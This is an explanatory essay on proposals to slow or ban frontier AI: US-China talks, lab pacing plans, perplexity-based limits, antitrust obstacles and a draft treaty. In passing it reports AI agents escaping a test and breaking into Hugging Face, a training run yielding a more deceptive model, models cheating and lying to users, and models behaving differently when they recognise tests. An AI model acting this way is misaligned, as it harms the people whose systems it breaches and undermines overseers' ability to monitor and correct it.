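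The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to strike first, on the basis of a forecast. When both countries have nuclear weapons, a government might doubt that its rival would bomb a data centre on its soil, and then the threat would not deter it. Lesser sabotage is more believable but might only delay a project, since a lab can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and spread its training over several sites.

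Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a precise line. That is true of some military threats, but it is less reassuring for AI because ordinary commercial work leads gradually towards the forbidden project. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in November and sold it to the public. It is unclear whether China should have regarded this as a provocation, and neither government has published a line that would settle the question.

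### What the two governments have agreed

An expert from Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, warns that governments worried about sabotage could mistake an accident for an attack. She considers a sweeping agreement between the United States and China unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, such as joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. The two countries have since agreed on a way to communicate.

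| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | First official talks on AI |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start a new dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Washington | They establish the dialogue and agree to create a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | According to Bessent, they agree that AI may not start major military action without a human |

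The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings warns against repeating. The channel then lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. She thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

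Some people have compared the incident channel of September 2026 to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

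A working channel could still be useful. If an American lab's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in. But they would have to know about it first. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the breach of its medical data, and a warning that late would do little to calm a crisis.

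*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would help each side judge the other's safety claims. It could also reveal what each side's models can do, which is one reason to expect the exchanges to start small.

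The evidence for an agreement on military AI is Bessent's account. About AI, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report of the meeting, mentions only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, the agreement restricts how armies use AI, not how companies train or release it.

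Neither government has offered to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two presidents are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

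## Proposals by AI companies to slow down together

Neither government has offered to slow down, but AI companies and their employees have made several proposals to do so together. The first dates from 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, but left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented this promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives.

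OpenAI is not known to have applied the promise to anyone. Its leaders would have had to decide that a competitor was both careful and likely to succeed within about two years, and then give up their own business. The charter gave outsiders no part in the decision. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an argument that Anthropic already qualifies. Anthropic may well be close enough to succeeding, given how fast its models are improving. Whether it is careful enough is disputed, and the November statement called it unsafe. Stepping aside for Anthropic would also have left Google, Meta and SpaceX still competing.

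*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new commitments on 26 April, and Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer included the promise to help another project. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so broadly that no one has the ring. If he is right, helping a single project to win would be a mistake. But the promise was meant to slow a race, and sharing AI widely does not do that.

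### The employees' letter

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios. On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reasons were that the labs might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

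The statement had 1,224 signatures the next day, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. An early tally that Mowshowitz quotes found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%), with percentages based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its safety head Saachi Jain, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but SpaceX was notably absent.

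Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the signatories as asking for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. The statement does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how to measure progress or how long a slowdown would last, and it commits no company to anything. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

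This openness made the statement easy to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or human extinction. He also thought that security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right, since people who disagree about the danger can still prepare for it together.

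Others doubted that the companies were sincere. After Anthropic called in June for a way to slow down, Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine and said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". In September, Musk responded favourably to a more specific plan from Amodei, though a favourable response does not commit him to slowing down.

### Amodei's three stages

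Amodei wrote in September that two things had changed his mind about the pace of AI: the growing role of AI in building its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers how dangerous AI might misbehave. Current models are much more informative. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spend the time on alignment. Labs would continue to train models in the meantime. His plan has three stages, which can overlap:

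1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its later promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

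Parekh says that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and officials in Washington called it a hoax.

### Five elements of a law

Anthropic could begin the first stage alone, but the second needs its competitors. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would bind all companies at or near the frontier, including any that would never join an agreement. It has five elements:

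- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses each frontier model when it begins training or internal use, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered by the law has to admit them.
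- **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of a model that reaches a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that labs may use for capabilities research. Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh also points out that giving officials the power to block training is close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using that power, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a company that complied would still be liable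 for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The speed limit is the most original element. During the wait, the company can still use its older model for research, so the delay to its research depends on how much better the new one is. A 90-day wait sets research back about 8 days if the new model would make it 10% faster, 45 days if it would double the pace, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule therefore hardly affects ordinary improvements but considerably slows a runaway acceleration.

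A lab could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". It could also describe capabilities research as safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day version of the rule allows. Some work is both, such as a better way to detect cheating during training, which makes a model more honest and more useful.

Some critics think Amodei would slow down far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first compared Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver should stop, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then total at most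 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days could total a year to a year and a half. His objection therefore applies much more to Anthropic's experiment than to the law Amodei proposes.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's, on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people also need limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

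Constantin (2026) sets out two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The labs would agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

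Pachocki had given a more concrete version eight days earlier. He proposed that developers should not cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of such a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which he expects to become less reliable.

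Neither text gives a number for the first limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if each lab can raise the limit when it feels ready, but the limit could hold a lab back for years if an outside body had to accept the safeguards first.

### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measurement, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". In pretraining, a model gives each possible next token a probability, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product.

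Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64. The fourth root of 64 is about 2.83, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. It is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

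OpenAI published its own scores for the first time in November. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that the company measured them on its internal source code. The table shows the scores from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), converted into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

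| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These differences look small for such a large change in ability, but many tokens are easy enough that even a weak model predicts them well. The rest can require real understanding. For example, following a proof helps a model predict its last line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use.

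Perplexity has practical advantages too. Nobody has to grade the answers, so it still works if models become more capable than their testers. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than computing power alone for this reason. A lab can track the score during pretraining and stop before it crosses a limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric" for many ways of pacing AI.

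### How a perplexity limit could fail

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, the company's models learned to reason at length and became far more useful. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

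Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall gained 13.3. Progress from later training and other improvements was therefore about 52% of the usual pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

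Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/4. One treats it as a single token, which gives a log-perplexity of 1.39. The other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each part a probability of 1/2, so its log-perplexity is 0.69 for the same prediction. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be difficult. One solution is to measure the error per character. Taylor and McCoy propose another in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

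Cheating is a harder problem. Developers under a limit would want their model to look worse than it is, which is much easier than making it look better on an ordinary benchmark. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise.

A few terrible predictions can give a more accurate model a worse perplexity score than a less accurate one. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 99% nine times out of ten, and one in a million the tenth time. Its log-perplexity is 1.39. A second model always gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. Its log-perplexity is better, at 0.92, even though it would choose the wrong token every time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the measure does not always favour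 the more accurate model. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its score on a known set of texts. Evaluators could make that harder by keeping the texts secret and examining how the lab trained the model.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to limiting models without also restricting research. He argues that labs would keep discovering better training methods, and capabilities could jump as soon as someone lifted the limit or stole the methods. He would rather limit computing power or require delays before deployment.

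Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, although Altman and Brockman want limits set relative to people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki writes that he does not know which abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a reason to pause and examine the model, based on a guess about which abilities come next.

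### The designs compared

| | OpenAI's promise of 2018 | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful rival is close to AGI | A new model begins training or internal use, is much stronger than the last, or reaches a capability threshold | A model reaches an agreed capability threshold |
| Measure | None | Tests for specific dangers | Perplexity, with other measurements |
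| Verification | OpenAI decides | Embedded evaluators, and government or licensed testers | Not specified |
| Enforcement | None | An agency can block training and release | Not specified |
| Firms outside it | Continue to race | The law covers every company near the frontier within its reach | Every frontier lab should join, with no answer to one that refuses |

Amodei's plan is much stronger than Altman and Brockman's on verification and enforcement, which matter most in a close race. A lab that stops at a voluntary limit falls behind any rival that ignores it. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules to prevent this, but they do not explain what would happen to a lab that broke them.

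OpenAI's measure is better in one respect, because two evaluators who run the same model on the same text will get the same perplexity, whereas the result of an alignment test can depend on whether the model recognises it as a test. An agency could combine the two proposals by using a drop in perplexity to decide when a model needs a closer look, and tests for specific dangers to decide whether the lab may continue. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI for its new measure.

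Neither proposal would bind Chinese developers. Amodei relies instead on negotiation and export controls, and he supports three bills in Congress that would tighten those controls. His rules would not apply to American companies well behind the frontier until they caught up.

The labs could adopt OpenAI's limits sooner because they wouldn't have to wait for Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign a bill. A private agreement between the labs also faces a legal obstacle.

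### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Lawfare explains that if a court considered a coordinated pause to be this kind of agreement, the pause would be illegal "per se", meaning automatically, whatever the companies' reasons. OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing" with a rival might have faced the same objection.

Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and reduced and the models meet a set safety standard. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies must commit. A shared test is easier to defend if each company remains free to release a model as soon as it passes. A promise that nobody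 will release a model before March looks more like a cartel, because customers have to wait even for a safe product.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, that a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Public support for a proposal is weaker evidence of a conspiracy than an actual agreement, but even a weak case can lead lawyers to tell their clients to stop talking to each other.

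Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their businesses from competition. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, since a company may want an agreement to cover the years before a law is passed, though a good law would remove much of the need for the exemption.

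Policymakers could allow AI companies to cooperate without granting a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law already allows genuine, narrowly designed safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter labs from testing models together or sharing safety information, even where this clearly benefits the public. It calls for antitrust policy to make room for such work while keeping its core principles. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption that covered safety tests and waiting periods, excluded agreements on prices and customers, and expired after a few years.

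Amodei's legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies don't have to agree on anything if a statute orders every frontier company to wait 60 days. Altman hopes the labs can discuss perplexity as part of the standards they promised to develop under the White House Accord. But a voluntary accord does not change antitrust law, so a binding limit would still need legal protection or a government order.

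### Who decides, who benefits and who pays

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself and to giving so much influence to the head of the company winning the race. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

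Amodei's November proposal partly answers this criticism, because lawmakers would write the rules and an agency would apply them. Altman and Brockman also write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they propose no procedure. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but said "we don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

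Other critics think the leading companies want to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and recommends structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. This suspicion is most convincing for a private agreement, because a few leading companies could use one to set rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. A limit on capability would instead let rivals catch up. If the leader had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a competitor at 0.76 could continue until it reached the same level, and the two would then have to compete on price.

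The choice of measure also affects companies differently. Unadjusted perplexity would be harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI, and Parekh notes that limiting computing power would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips in a way that capability thresholds would not. Each company therefore has a reason to prefer particular rules regardless of its views on safety, and this is a good argument for having someone other than the companies choose the rules.

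Slowing down also has downsides for people outside the industry. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement as viemccoy promised to oppose a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the benefits, even a one-year delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

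Whether a delay is worth the benefits it gives up depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next fifty years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year delay then gives up one-fiftieth of the benefits. Soares says experts are divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. At 2%, the delay is worthwhile only if it removes the entire risk. At 20%, it has to remove only about a twelfth of the risk. The case for waiting is stronger if benefits to later generations are counted, and weaker if people who are already ill are given extra weight.

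## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence by treaty

The plans from Amodei and OpenAI would let labs continue towards superintelligence at a controlled pace. Others want governments to ban anyone from building it, and one research group has drafted a treaty to do so.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but no major lab paused.

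On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting work to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and several religious leaders. Signatories from opposing sides of US politics include Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

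The 2023 letter applied to the next model of every leading lab, but only for a limited time. Under the 2025 statement, which does not cover existing AI or specialised tools, developers would have to convince scientists and the public before going ahead, however long that took. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both, said the new proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures.

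The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. A law or treaty would also need a way to tell in advance whether a particular training run would produce superintelligence, and the statement does not provide one.

### Why supporters do not rely on better tests

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, "including regulators or an international standards body". Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar situations.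 Developers have not fully succeeded in stopping their models from cheating at tasks and lying to users.

Scher and colleagues argue that a release test comes too late because the dangerous model already exists. A test might show that the model is unsafe but not how to fix it. The hardest problems may also appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from the first failure. They therefore want to stop development before such a model is trained, and consider even a 10% chance of human extinction far too high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI outperformed people at every task.

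The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before any release decision, and the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its training had produced a more deceptive model. But OpenAI caught the deception, and both failures were recoverable. These cases show that current alignment methods are unreliable, but not whether researchers could improve them on weaker models in time for stronger ones, as Amodei and OpenAI are counting on.

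### What the draft agreement requires

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions made by a technical body that runs the system.

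Because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft limits the number of calculations instead:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, after seeing the code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

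Any unauthorised run above these limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, into declared sites. It would register the chips' type, number and location, and update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work to check for forbidden training. If they could not verify what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track new chips from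 the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications could continue. Each country would set penalties, and American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

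A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection, and the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. If those failed, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This would also apply to countries outside the agreement, including any that withdrew.

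### The limits applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second in training. If OpenAI's processors were at least that fast, the run would have needed approval after 100 seconds and become illegal in under three hours. A hypothetical 60-day run at that rate would have used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or 500 times the limit.

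OpenAI could keep selling Astra under inspection but could hardly change it, because further training on the same processors would reach the separate limit for older models in about 17 minutes. The limit applies to training that makes a model safer as well as training that makes it more capable, so OpenAI might need an exemption to correct a fault like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2.

The draft would therefore prohibit much more than the last step to superintelligence. No company could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which has been available to download since January 2025, because R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is above the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of calculations.

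### Hidden chips

Scher and colleagues answer a series of objections, which they chose themselves. Verification is the most technical of these. Their estimates show why large sites are the easier part:

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easily, from satellite images and power use |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably quite easily |
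| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | With more difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

A single unregistered cluster of 16 chips would take two years to break the main limit. But 100 such clusters working together without loss of speed could do it in about a week, so the draft bans research into spreading training across sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. To find hidden chips, the researchers propose using sales records, spies and whistleblowers, and offering whistleblowers asylum.

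The inspection rule has a flaw that the proposal does not discuss. The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would then have to depend on its own intelligence services, as both do now.

A newer and more serious problem is that the draft's reason for letting companies run existing models may soon no longer hold. In August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, with more invasive checks. Models now seem close to that point, since OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Inspectors would need to find out what models were working on, which is much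 harder than finding out whether a data centre is training a new one.

### Better algorithms

A limit on training calculations weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years and become legal. Eventually, people could train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once, as happened in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

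Scher and colleagues consider research bans normally a bad idea, but propose one here because they see no other way to make the limits last. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and few people would work on something illegal. They note that the United States already restricts publication of nuclear weapons research. But nuclear weapons also need rare materials, whereas a few researchers could test a new training method on ordinary hardware. If AI can do the research itself, the number of human experts also becomes a less useful guide to whether a ban can be enforced.

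### Lost benefits

The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues could last for decades. They accept that the world would give up useful AI, but existing models and specialised tools would remain available. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can end early.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. In the earlier example of fifty equal years of benefits, a halt that removed a 20% risk entirely would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than ten years. For a 90% risk, the limit would be 45 years. People who put the risk at 20% can justify a halt of several decades only if they also give weight to benefits further in the future.

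A shorter halt might be enough if AI could do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve alignment, and that systems that could solve it may be too dangerous to trust with the work. Their argument is a good reason not to depend on automated research, but it does not show that such research will fail.

### Power and force

The agreement would give two governments control over the world's most powerful computers, along with a list of researchers to watch. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this, and suggest narrow powers and public reporting as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is strong against an unrestricted race but weaker against the milder law Amodei proposes, which would also restrain the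 labs without giving China a veto over American training runs.

Enforcement by bombing has the most dangerous side effects. Scher and colleagues call it a last resort and would require the attacker to explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Stating these limits publicly would at least give a suspected country clearer warning than the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But a country that never joined the treaty has not agreed to accept an attack, and one with nuclear weapons might use them to retaliate. The council is supposed to review each attack afterwards, but its consensus rule could let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

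### Public opinion and governments in late 2026

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which eight in ten respondents also wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. That view is closer to the companies' plans for pacing development than to a halt lasting decades, although a person could want AI development to continue and still oppose superintelligence.

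Polls on superintelligence also find majorities against building it now, but the best-known poll is by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. According to Hardin, 64% of its respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, since someone can want regulation and still want American labs to win. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a specific ban. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) says that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a federal department of AI and prohibit superintelligence permanently, which goes further than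 the 2025 statement.

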